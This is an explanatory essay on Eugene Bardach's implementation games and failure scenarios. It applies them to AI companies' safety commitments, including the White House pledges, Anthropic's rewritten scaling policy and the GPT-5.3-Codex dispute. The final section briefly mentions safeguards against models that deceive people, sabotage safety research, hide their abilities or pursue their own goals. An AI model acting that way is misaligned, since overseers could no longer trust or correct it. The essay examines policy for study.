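# Bardach's "The Implementation Game" and writing scenarios of how AI rules get gamed

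## Bardach's book and the games it describes

*The Implementation Game: What Happens After a Bill Becomes a Law* is a 1977 book by the American political scientist Eugene Bardach. It is about implementation, the process of changing what people and organisations do to match a policy after a government adopts it. Bardach describes how officials, contractors, companies and other interested parties delay a policy, drain its budget or distort its purpose while they carry it out. He calls the manoeuvres that recur implementation games and gives them names. He also advises policy designers to write stories beforehand about how a policy is likely to fail, a method he calls scenario-writing. Laws on artificial intelligence, and the voluntary commitments that accompany them, raise the same problem because the companies they bind control much of what is needed to make the rules work.

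Bardach (1940–2026) taught at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was one of the founding faculty of the public policy school in 1970, according to the World Government Summit's *Eugene Bardach*. He first studied how laws pass. His 1972 book, *The Skill Factor in Politics*, describes how a coalition that most observers gave little chance overhauled California's law on involuntary psychiatric commitment between 1965 and 1967. The new law, the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, led to the emptying of the state's mental hospitals. Morain's *The Complicated Birth of the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act* reports that all three legislators it is named after later found fault with it, although two of them had once called it a Magna Carta for hospital patients. Bardach returned to California's mental health services for some of the cases in *The Implementation Game* (1977).

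Bardach's book followed widespread disappointment with the American social programs of the 1960s. Political scientists had begun to publish detailed accounts of how individual federal decisions fared in one or more cities, and most of these accounts were gloomy. The standard example comes from *Implementation* (Wildavsky and Pressman, 1973), whose subtitle includes the words "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All". In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration announced that it would spend over $23 million in Oakland, California, and create 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents of the inner city, most of them black. The Port of Oakland was to build an aircraft hangar, which World Airways would lease, and a marine terminal with access roads. The agency would finance the work only after approving the prospective employer's plan for hiring from minority groups, and the many parties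 involved struggled to agree on these plans. After three years the agency had spent $4 million and the program had created 68 jobs. Several parties holding out for their own terms was enough to produce this result, even if none of them opposed creating jobs in Oakland.

### Words, and the people who must act on them

Bardach begins by narrowing the word "implementation" to the transition in which a policy that exists only on paper starts to change what people do. People also use the word for a superior's approval of a recommendation, which comes before this transition, and for the settled routines of an office, which come after it. A mandate, whether a statute, a court ruling or an order inside a bureaucracy, is a collection of words, and Bardach objects to talk of translating policy into action because words do not turn into deeds. When an agency writes regulations under a statute, it produces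 more words, and getting people to act on them is a new implementation problem.

Bardach uses the term "program elements" for the things a policy needs to work. They include money, staff, inspectors, permits, administrative rules, ways to hold people accountable, the consent of other officials, the willing participation of the program's clients, and someone to settle disputes. The designer usually controls few of them. Often this hardly matters. For example, the tax collector will obviously handle a new sales tax, and an office can buy its supplies from any of a dozen sellers. The elements to worry about are the essential ones that no one is sure to provide.

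Bardach then assumes that nobody supplies an element unless it is in their interest, or their organisation's, to do so. He calls this an axiom and does not try to prove it, and "interest" is loose enough to fit almost any conduct after the fact. The assumption is useful because it makes the designer ask what each supplier stands to gain, which is usually less than the designer hopes. A new mandate arrives, in Bardach's phrase, in "a world already in motion", where many people barely notice it. Some of those who do notice object to it, and many others see a way to pursue purposes they already had.

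Many suppliers do not know at first what is in their interest, because it depends on what the others will do, so they wait and bargain for better terms. Agreements accumulate slowly, and old ones lapse while new ones are still being discussed, for example when an election changes the party in power, inflation outruns the budget, or a reorganisation removes the manager who had promised to help. The parties begin to accuse one another of bad faith, which makes the next agreement harder. The number of suppliers can itself be a serious obstacle. If ten suppliers each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time.

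"Game" is Bardach's metaphor for this bargaining. He uses it to draw attention to the players, what each sees as the stakes, their tactics and resources, and the rules, including those about fair play. He did not mean game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, which requires a definite list of players, moves and payoffs. Bardach thought the politics of implementation too subtle, and too full of error and miscalculation, for that kind of model. The games also affect one another. For instance, a bureau that wins a larger budget has more to bargain with in its next dispute over jurisdiction.

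Bardach offers a checklist of games, which he identifies mainly by their stakes and sorts by the damage they do: diversion of resources, deflection of goals, resistance to administrative control, and dissipation of energies. He concedes that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary, because one game can do several kinds of damage. An early reviewer presented the book as an attempt to improve on recent efforts to think systematically about implementation, with the game metaphor as its main tool.

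### Games over money and over goals

Pork Barrel is the easiest of the resource games to measure. Legislators spread a program's money over as many districts as they can, which does little harm unless the program needs a minimum concentration of money to work. The Model Cities program of the late 1960s did, and its designers wanted to saturate between two and ten declining cities with federal money. By the time Congress had finished, the program had 150 cities and half the money, so the average city could expect at most a thirtieth of what the designers had intended.

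Players can also leave the money alone and go for the policy's purpose. Opponents do not always fight a bill in the legislature. Some stay quiet, Bardach suggests, because they count on winning more, with less publicity, after it passes. Where the policy is a regulation, he calls the game Keeping the Peace. He had in mind the American programs of his own time for product safety, worker health, environmental protection and fair hiring, which followed an older wave of economic regulation by bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission. A program of this kind gives zealots a chance to take over the regulator, and it gives their opponents a reason to move in and neutralise it. The opponents have four manoeuvres:

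- They install sympathisers at or near the top of the enforcement agency.
- They influence the writing of regulations, standards and guidelines so that these condone existing practice, either openly or through generous exemptions.
- They lighten the penalties for violations.
- They set a high standard of proof for violations and put the whole burden of proof on the agency.

None of this requires repealing the law. According to Bardach, political leaders often offer little resistance because they dislike continual turmoil and because many who backed the program wanted a gesture more than they wanted much regulation. In many cases, he adds, the firms not only neutralise the agency but also use it to run a cartel.

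The expectation of later games affects which laws people fight for. In the 1970s, many policy analysts favoured taxes on effluent to control pollution, while industry tended to resist taxes more than legal orders. Bardach gives two reasons. Firms could probably combat orders more easily, and they feared that the government would start using a pollution tax to raise revenue.

That second worry is about Piling On, a game in which a program's early success attracts people who care little for its aim but want to use its popularity. In the end the original goal may disappear under their additions, or the coalition supporting the program may collapse. Bardach's example is affirmative action in the United States. On his account, the term once meant a preference for minority applicants who were otherwise equal to their rivals, but over ten or fifteen years it came to mean quotas. Many liberals who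 had supported the narrower idea then withdrew their energy even from the original goal. The example is contentious, since people who favoured the broader policy could describe the same history as a program growing to fit its task. Bardach partly concedes this when he writes that Piling On is, in some sense, just another name for ordinary incremental politics, of the kind that had carried the country from limited health insurance for the poor to what he took to be the brink of insurance for everyone.

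*Information Systems and Organizational Change* (Keen, 1980), which applies Bardach's games to computer projects, describes a more deliberate version of piling on. Legislators in one American state had attached accountability measures for teachers to a school finance bill. Teachers' unions opposed such measures, and the state's education department sided with them. The department proposed six comprehensive programs, all of which needed more data, and scheduled about 30 public meetings under the title "The Search for Consensus". The meetings generated 44 accountability measures, and the program died. Bardach's players pile on because they want something from a program, whereas these opponents did so to get rid of it.

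### Evading control and wearing a program down

Some program elements come from people inside a chain of command, but even they may not do as they are told. Bardach borrows the economist Anthony Downs's law that the harder a superior tries to control subordinates, the harder they work to evade or counteract the control. Occasionally they defy it outright, which Bardach calls massive resistance, but that usually takes coordination. More often they play Procrastination or Tokenism. In Tokenism, they appear to comply but contribute little of substance. A hypothetical employer in a program like Oakland's could submit an excellent hiring plan and then hire hardly anybody under it.

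Keen explains that these two games appeal because open opposition is risky and organisations change so slowly that a little delay or a token effort is often enough. Tokenism has a further advantage over plain refusal, because the overseer has received something and must now show that it is inadequate. Both games are hardest to beat when the player is nearly the only possible supplier, such as the one agency in direct contact with the program's clients, because the overseer cannot credibly threaten to go elsewhere. Bardach thought this difficulty was greater in government than in business, because market discipline is stricter than that of a legislature or a budget office.

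The remaining games mostly use up time and goodwill. In Not Our Problem, agencies avoid a responsibility that looks burdensome or unglamorous. Three California state agencies spent almost a year trying to avoid writing licensing regulations for community care facilities for the mentally ill, which were important because the state was emptying its mental hospitals. Bardach expects this game especially where an agency receives new duties without a matching increase in its budget. A designer can easily overlook it because the players don't have to oppose the policy, and a list of the policy's opponents would probably have left out all three agencies.

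The other nine games need less explanation.

| Game | What the players do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Money | Unqualified, unmotivated or overpriced contractors win key government work | Managers hate to admit the mistake, which gives the contractor a hold over them |
| Budget | Bureau chiefs spend all they can, since high spending supports the next request | Offices that hand out grants move more money to less effect |
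| Funding | Grant recipients pad their requests and foil the donor's monitoring | The donor cannot tell what its money achieves |
| Easy Life | Officials work only in convenient, habitual ways | A policy that needs a break with custom stalls |
| Up for Grabs | Rival supporters of a program compete to define its purpose | The US Small Business Administration, founded in 1953, went first to sympathisers of big business, turned towards minority-owned firms under President Johnson, and largely turned back under President Nixon |
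| Tenacity | A party blocks progress until the others meet its terms | Holdouts overplay their hand and everyone gives up |
| Territory | Agencies defend or extend their jurisdiction | Offices that should coordinate their work do not |
| Odd Man Out | Parties keep their own exit open while drawing others into costs they will hesitate to write off | Stalemate, apparently the fate of one effort to develop aircraft with vertical or short take-off |
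| Reputation | Individuals seek credit for boldness, toughness or innovation | Posturing demoralises people who do useful but less visible work |

The list has some independent support. Keen found examples of most of Bardach's tactics in a study of information systems for education policy in state governments, so they are not limited to federal poverty programs. The Reputation game was common there: a manager would sponsor an advanced computer system, take the credit, and move to another post before the project collapsed. But Keen does not always use the names as Bardach did. Keen illustrates Keeping the Peace with a manager who decides to work closely with the marketing department to keep both sides happy, an example that no longer involves a regulator.

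The evidence also leans towards failure because, as Keen remarks, most political scientists who studied implementation in those years wrote about programs that went wrong, with a study of the Polaris submarine project as a rare exception. Cases of failure can show how a manoeuvre does damage, but not how often the same manoeuvre occurs in programs that succeed anyway. Motives are hard to establish too, since people who have quietly sunk a project do not publicize it, and an observer has to infer what they wanted.

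### Who plays, and when the policy itself is at fault

Most of the players in Bardach's book are public agencies, legislators and recipients of grants, although its subtitle suggests a general account of what happens when a law is applied to the people it governs. Of the fifteen games described here, only Keeping the Peace is by definition about regulated firms. Firms appear in Easy Money as contractors, and Bardach presents even Tokenism and Procrastination mainly as ways for subordinates to handle their superiors. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Eugene Bardach* lists a separate book of his on the enforcement of safety and environmental regulation.

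Anyone trying to predict what regulated companies will do can therefore apply only one of the games directly and must adapt the rest by analogy. The Tokenism game adapts well, since a company can send a regulator an empty document as easily as an official can send one to a minister. The Budget game doesn't, because a company has no annual appropriation to defend.

Games do not account for every disappointing result. Bardach considers implementation successful if a policy reaches its goals without unreasonable delay or cost, but he is wary of calling every shortfall a failure of implementation. The 1962 estimate for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system was $792 million, and Bardach expected the final cost to be double that. Such an overrun can reflect an estimate that was too low from the start. Policymakers also sometimes mandate results they have no power to obtain. Federal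 officials in West Germany regularly told state officials to make rapid progress against pollution, although the federal government had very little authority in that field, and Bardach thinks it wrong to blame implementation for the result.

A policy can also rest on a mistaken idea. If rent control eventually leads to housing shortages and decaying buildings, the officials who administered it did not cause these problems and could not have prevented them by working harder. Bardach writes that good implementation cannot make up for bad policy, just as a better compass and straight edge cannot help anyone square the circle. Obstruction may even be justified; Keen observes that many innovations are "dumb ideas" and that people can have valid reasons to stop them. When the policy is the problem, Bardach faults the implementation process for failing to help the people in charge see their mistake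 and correct it. He thinks designers should sometimes leave room for trial and error from the start.

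## How to write a scenario of a policy's failure, and whether it helps

Designers can use Bardach's list of games to write scenarios of how a policy might fail, then change the policy until the scenarios end better. In Keen's summary, the 1977 book advises designers to ask "who can foul it up."

### Six steps for the designer

Bardach described a fuller design procedure in a chapter for Majone and Quade's *Pitfalls of Analysis* (1980). It has six steps:

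1. Check the theory behind the policy. It should assume that most people act mostly out of a fairly narrow self-interest, and it should allow for awkward facts such as a shortage of competent managers.
2. Choose a simple administrative strategy that relies on bureaucracy as little as possible. Bardach prefers taxes and other market-like devices, and he distrusts heavy auditing and long written procedures.
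3. List the program elements and write beside each one who could supply it.
4. Go through the games with this list in hand. For each game, ask who is likely to play it and with what effect. If the effect is unacceptable, look for other players whose own games would prevent it or make up for it.
5. Arrange for help after adoption, such as mediators, a project manager, or a powerful patron with informants in the field.
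6. Phase the policy in so that it makes more influential friends than influential enemies while it is still vulnerable.

The fourth step produces the stories. In this step, Bardach also suggests setting one game against another, since he does not expect a designer to stop people from playing games. For instance, a designer who expects factory owners to file token safety reports could give unions the right to read them, because unions have their own reasons to complain. Bardach admits that he knows of no simple way to find such pairings.

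Bardach wants this work to start early. By the end of a project, analysts and politicians are committed to the main decisions, and anyone who raises doubts risks being called a defeatist or an ally of the opposition. Many people also avoid the task because it is unpleasant. Bardach calls it "concentrated pessimism" and recommends a sense of irony. Starting early also makes it hard to decide how closely to involve the people who will carry out the policy. They may refuse to cooperate later if they are kept too far from the drafting, but close involvement may give saboteurs among them enough ammunition and allies to destroy the policy.

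Keen complained in 1980 that research on implementation, in political science as well as in computing, offered few guidelines and some very pessimistic conclusions. The six steps answer only part of this complaint, since the fourth leaves the hardest judgements to the designer. Keen's own response was to adapt Bardach's method into a checklist for managers of computer projects, with questions under five headings:

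| Heading | What the manager asks |
|---|---|
| Basic objectives | What exactly do I want to get done, as distinct from what the system will look like? Who controls the resources, directly or indirectly? |
| Dilemmas of administration | Does anyone have a monopoly on a critical element? Can I work around the owners or buy them off? Will they respond with delay or token help? |
| Games | Which games are likely to divert resources, deflect goals or dissipate energy? Can I prevent them by redesigning the project? |
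| Delay | How much should I expect? What do I have to bargain with? |
| Fixing the game | Which senior people could help, and what would they gain by it? |

Keen also explains that some redesigns work because most of the games exploit vague goals and weak controls. The Reputation game, for example, works only if nobody has specified what a computer system must deliver and when, so a firm commitment to staged delivery makes it much harder to play. Keen's other main remedy is to keep a project small and simple, which he thinks is often intellectually harder than designing a complicated one.

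### Telling the story from the future

Bardach's (2012) textbook *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* presents scenario-writing as a guard against excessive optimism. Bardach gives an ethical reason for doing it, because other people usually suffer if the advice is wrong. The writer starts with a list of bad outcomes, such as long delays, runaway costs, a fraud scandal, or benefits that go to an unintended group. For each outcome, the writer imagines looking back from some years ahead and explains how it happened. Bardach recommends the future perfect tense ("will have collapsed") because it encourages concrete detail, which stimulates the imagination.

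In one of Bardach's scenarios, the government launches, with great fanfare, a program to subsidise research on fish protein concentrate, a cheap and nutritious food additive. Five years later, the US Food and Drug Administration has stalled it permanently because the agency could not fit the product into its standard review procedures. Nobody in the scenario opposes cheap protein, but the program fails because it needs approval from an agency that has no routine for granting it. A designer who thought only about researchers and food companies could easily miss this. Bardach does not redesign the program, but one obvious change would be to agree on a review procedure with the agency before paying for much of the research.

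A single story like this can miss how people adapt to a policy and to one another, so Bardach advises the analyst to imagine being each affected party in turn. His example is laws that require employers to tell workers which chemicals they have been exposed to and let workers examine the health records their employers keep. A worker might use the information to demand higher pay, sue, or put pressure on a union representative. An employer who expects this might stop keeping any records the law does not explicitly require, or allow doctors to run only selected tests, which could leave less information for anyone to find.

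Some adaptations help the policy. In the 1970s, American retailers were evading their warranties by selling customers' instalment debts to banks, which could collect the money without having to repair defective products. When the Federal Trade Commission removed this protection, bankers objected that mending toasters was no job for them. However, a bank could hire repairers, or it could refuse to buy debts from retailers it did not trust to honour their warranties, which would police the retailers at no cost to the government.

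The method depends on the analyst's imagination. In his chapter for Majone and Quade, Bardach writes that foreseeing such problems takes an active imagination coupled to a "dirty mind", and that analysts without one should find collaborators who have one. The advice is sensible, but the method is still hard to check, because two analysts may write different stories about the same policy and neither can tell which games both have missed.

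A designer also cannot tell from a plausible story how likely the failure is. The textbook's break-even analysis helps with this. Suppose an official would support a chain of wildlife refuges if it had at least an even chance of working. The analyst can imagine several ways for it to fail: federal money does not arrive, the governor loses interest, or developers block two of the sites. The analyst then only has to judge whether these possibilities together push the chance of success below one half, without giving each one an exact probability.

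### The fixer

Bardach's fifth step provides for help after a policy is adopted, because good design cannot prevent every failure. The most powerful helper is the fixer, a person with political power who follows the policy and steps in to keep it on course. Bardach also considers two weaker substitutes, mediators and project managers. Mediators are scarce in government because the work requires moral authority and brings little political reward. Project managers, like those who ran the Polaris submarine project, concentrate responsibility in one place. But where people disagree about a project's aims, its manager tends to become another player with a budget and a reputation to defend. The manager's authority also comes from superiors, so people who dislike a decision can appeal to them.

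A fixer is the person they would appeal to. Typical fixers are influential legislators or senior political appointees who were closely involved in getting the policy adopted. They can settle disputes others bring them, or they can look for problems themselves and coax or bully people into cooperating. Either way, they need staff to handle the details and a wide network of informal "eyes and ears" to report problems.

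Few people with enough power to be a fixer want the job. Most of the work happens out of sight. Legislators find the work itself unattractive and get no credit for it from voters or colleagues. Political appointees rarely stay in one post long enough to master the details, and the effort does little for their reputations. Bardach's own axiom about self-interest implies that a designer who simply counts on a fixer to appear has left an essential program element with no one to supply it.

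Keen thought companies could solve this problem by making the role a proper job. He recommended putting a senior manager in charge of information systems, with a steering committee for support and full authority to negotiate between departments. He cited research finding that technical groups with their own budgets, senior titles and the right to refuse requests did better than groups that only provided a service. A legislature has no comparable way to reward a member for looking after an old law.

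### A simulation of the Oakland program

Bardach had doubts about formal models, but he and a co-author later built a computer simulation of the Oakland jobs program. They used system dynamics, a method that represents a policy as stocks (such as money or unemployed people), the flows that increase or reduce them, and the feedback between them. Their model covers hiring, training, company spending and the government's reimbursement of it.

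Oakland's planned training scheme never materialised, so the builders first ran the model with no training and with 100 unemployed people who were already qualified. After six simulated years, the program had spent about $10 million and created about 100 jobs, close to the builders' estimates of what really happened. The match on jobs is weak evidence for the model, because companies in it can hire only qualified people, and the builders chose the figure of 100 because they knew the real program had created no more jobs than that.

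They learned more by changing the assumptions. With a flawless scheme that could train 500 people a year and a fully cooperative company, employment took more than a decade to approach the government's goal, but the government wanted the jobs within five years. With the same training but little or no cooperation from the company, employment levelled off below the goal. The model also includes a sanction that can backfire, because when the government delays payment over slow hiring, an uncooperative company retaliates by hiring even more slowly.

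A written scenario could blame Oakland's failure on the missing training scheme. The simulation adds quantities and timing, and its results suggest that training alone would not have saved the program. But whoever runs it has to set the company's level of cooperation by hand, so it can work out the consequences of a game only after someone has thought of the game. Its builders recommend using it alongside written stories of failure.

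### Experiments on imagining failure

The closest experimental evidence comes from the premortem, an exercise in which a group assumes that a plan has already failed and explains why. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the usual procedure, which the psychologist Gary Klein set out in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan, announces that it has failed spectacularly, and has everyone write down reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan. In one military project, a previously silent team member pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but had been reluctant to mention it.

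Premortems and Bardach's scenarios both look back from an imagined failure. A premortem brings out what team members know but haven't said, whereas Bardach's analyst has to work out what people outside the team will want, which those people may have good reason to hide. Evidence that premortems work is therefore only indirect support for scenario-writing.

The most frequently repeated result is also weaker than it sounds. It comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, people in the study who treated an event as certain to have happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the study did not assess the quality of the reasons. It therefore does not support the word "correctly" in *Performing a Project Premortem*, where Klein cites it and writes that imagining an event has already happened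 "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". A management textbook repeats the figure in *Perform a Project “Premortem” to Fix Problems Before They Happen*.

Other experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. In a 2010 study that Collins summarises, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect when 53 students considered a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between groups and individuals, though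 a sample that small could easily miss a modest one.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident in the plan. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who imagine or explain a hypothetical event then judge it more likely, an effect they call explanation bias. A premortem could therefore lower confidence even in a good plan, and a vivid scenario about an industry taking over its regulator could make that outcome seem likelier than it is. Bardach's advice to be realistic offers little protection, because a well-told story feels realistic. Explaining a different outcome as well helps more, provided that people can easily imagine that outcome. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt that instructs a language model to explain why the consensus forecast turned out to be far too high, and then why it turned out to be far too low. A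 policy designer could likewise write a story of success alongside each story of failure.

Better evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, also summarised by Collins. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. A panel of experts judged the results blind. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were creative and plausible, and they proposed more effective changes. The exercise was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting hard-to-predict risks that the people on that project had missed. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, with only about 17 to 25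 teams.

Some evidence suggests that premortems also improve performance. When 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less after a premortem than after the standard military review of a plan. They took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises.

Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports less favourable results from work with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. In their four studies, 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did not lead them to do more to improve their results. If policy designers react the same way, they will fill their scenarios with scheming opponents, overlook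 their own mistakes and leave the policy unchanged. But a team whose job is to revise a plan may behave differently from these participants, who were thinking about their own predictions and goals.

None of these experiments followed a real policy from its design to its results. A proper test would compare similar policies designed with and without scenarios, and would take years. Even then, success would be hard to see, because a game that a designer foresees and blocks never happens. In 1980 Bardach wrote that a thoughtful analyst would have found the failure of the 1976 American swine flu vaccination campaign "utterly predictable", but he was writing after it had failed. Scenarios that designers date and publish before a policy takes effect would be better evidence, because others could compare them with what happened.

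## How AI developers have kept, weakened or avoided their safety commitments

People who accuse AI companies of gaming safety rules may mean any of four things:

- Breaking a rule: the duty applies to the company, and the company does not carry it out.
- Lawful avoidance: the company arranges its conduct so that the duty does not apply.
- Getting the rule changed: the rule's authors weaken or withdraw it. They may be legislators under pressure or, if the rule is voluntary, the company itself.
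- Delay: the duty survives but takes effect later, because the company is slow or lawmakers move the deadline.

Breach, lawful avoidance and delay call for different responses. A heavier fine may deter a breach, but only better drafting can stop lawful avoidance. Delay may need no remedy. When the European Union postponed parts of its AI Act, supporters argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the necessary technical standards were ready. However, moving a deadline lets existing practice continue for longer. It also gives opponents more time to try the four manoeuvres of Keeping the Peace, the game in which they weaken a regulation after its adoption, although the delay is not in itself one of those manoeuvres.

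No published study seems to have applied Bardach's games to AI developers. The comparisons here are tentative because the games depend on what the players want, and the public record mostly shows what companies did.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

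*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two people scored each company separately. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

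A low score does not show that a company broke its promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security would score zero for security if it published nothing about it. Governments can be just as hard to check. In 2023, Stanford researchers could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements on AI for US federal agencies, but the agencies may have done some of the remaining work without making it public.

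The scores on individual commitments are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Only Anthropic described a program to detect insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none earned more than two of the three points.) This pattern roughly fits Bardach's axiom about self-interest, although companies also have a good reason to keep their security arrangements secret.

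Some of the scores could reflect Tokenism, in which a player appears to comply but contributes little. Every company earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But Wang and colleagues found only seven companies whose forums showed evidence of sharing information about risks. A company that joined and then shared nothing would be playing Tokenism, though public documents cannot show what members told one another in private.

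Companies earned other points because the commitments were poorly drafted. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and so satisfied the indicators without doing anything. The White House had asked companies with very different businesses to sign the same text, and its wording was also vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

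### Anthropic rewrites its framework

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic had published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Checking whether a company has published a framework is easy, but a company can keep its promise to publish one and still change what it requires.

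Anthropic's framework originally used "if-then" rules, which required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide that protection. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed this language and turned the most demanding security measures, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

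Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high, and longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

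The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Under the distinction above, Anthropic changed the rule, which it had the power to do, and it says it did so before its models reached the higher levels. But people who had relied on the promise to pause still lost something.

People disagree about how firm that promise ever was. From the start, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore think the pause was always conditional, but say Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

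Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's rewrite of its rules at first but came to support it on balance. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that finding. Keeping the promise and then using the escape clause would have given it a similar incentive to play down the added risk. Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits what it will not do. This is a good argument for candour, but any company could use it to drop any burdensome promise that its rivals have not made. Williams and Freund themselves worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting duties. They also suggest less burdensome promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a highly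 capable model.

According to Anthropic's revision log (2026), the company announced on 10 February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the requirement for a written argument and replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

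The timing had been similar in May 2025, when Anthropic activated a new set of safeguards and, in the same month, narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A company has the most reason to weaken a rule just before it takes effect, but that is also when its staff learn what the rule requires in practice, so the dates do not establish the motive. In the February case, Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground as the written case would have.

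The closest match in Bardach's list is a manoeuvre in Keeping the Peace, where opponents get standards rewritten to condone existing practice. Anthropic wrote its own standards, so it had no regulator to persuade. However, not all its changes weakened the policy. Version 3.0 added public Risk Reports every three to six months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

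Anthropic has also admitted to some breaches. In October 2024 it reported completing one round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

### California's law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Each company writes its own framework, so the law largely enforces whatever the company chooses to promise.

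The first prominent dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and accused the company of breaking the law.

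OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said that a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself require the extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the company did apply other protections as part of what it called its cybersecurity safety stack, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. These do not settle whether OpenAI also had to add the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

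Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke its own rule and perhaps the law, while under OpenAI's reading the duty never applied. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* files the case under "evading the rules" and argues that companies write the standards by which others judge them. That criticism holds under either reading. A company bound by an ambiguous rule it wrote can clarify the rule at the moment of release, as OpenAI did. SB 53 lets developers write the first draft of their own rules, whereas the regulated firms Bardach describes had to influence an agency to get a favourable guideline.

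A second dispute followed in July 2026, over an OpenAI model the company was using internally. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have reached "critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. He said OpenAI must put certain safeguards in place at that level before it continues development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, also thought that a plain reading of the framework put the model at that level. This dispute was over how dangerous the model was, which is even harder for outsiders to judge than the meaning of a sentence.

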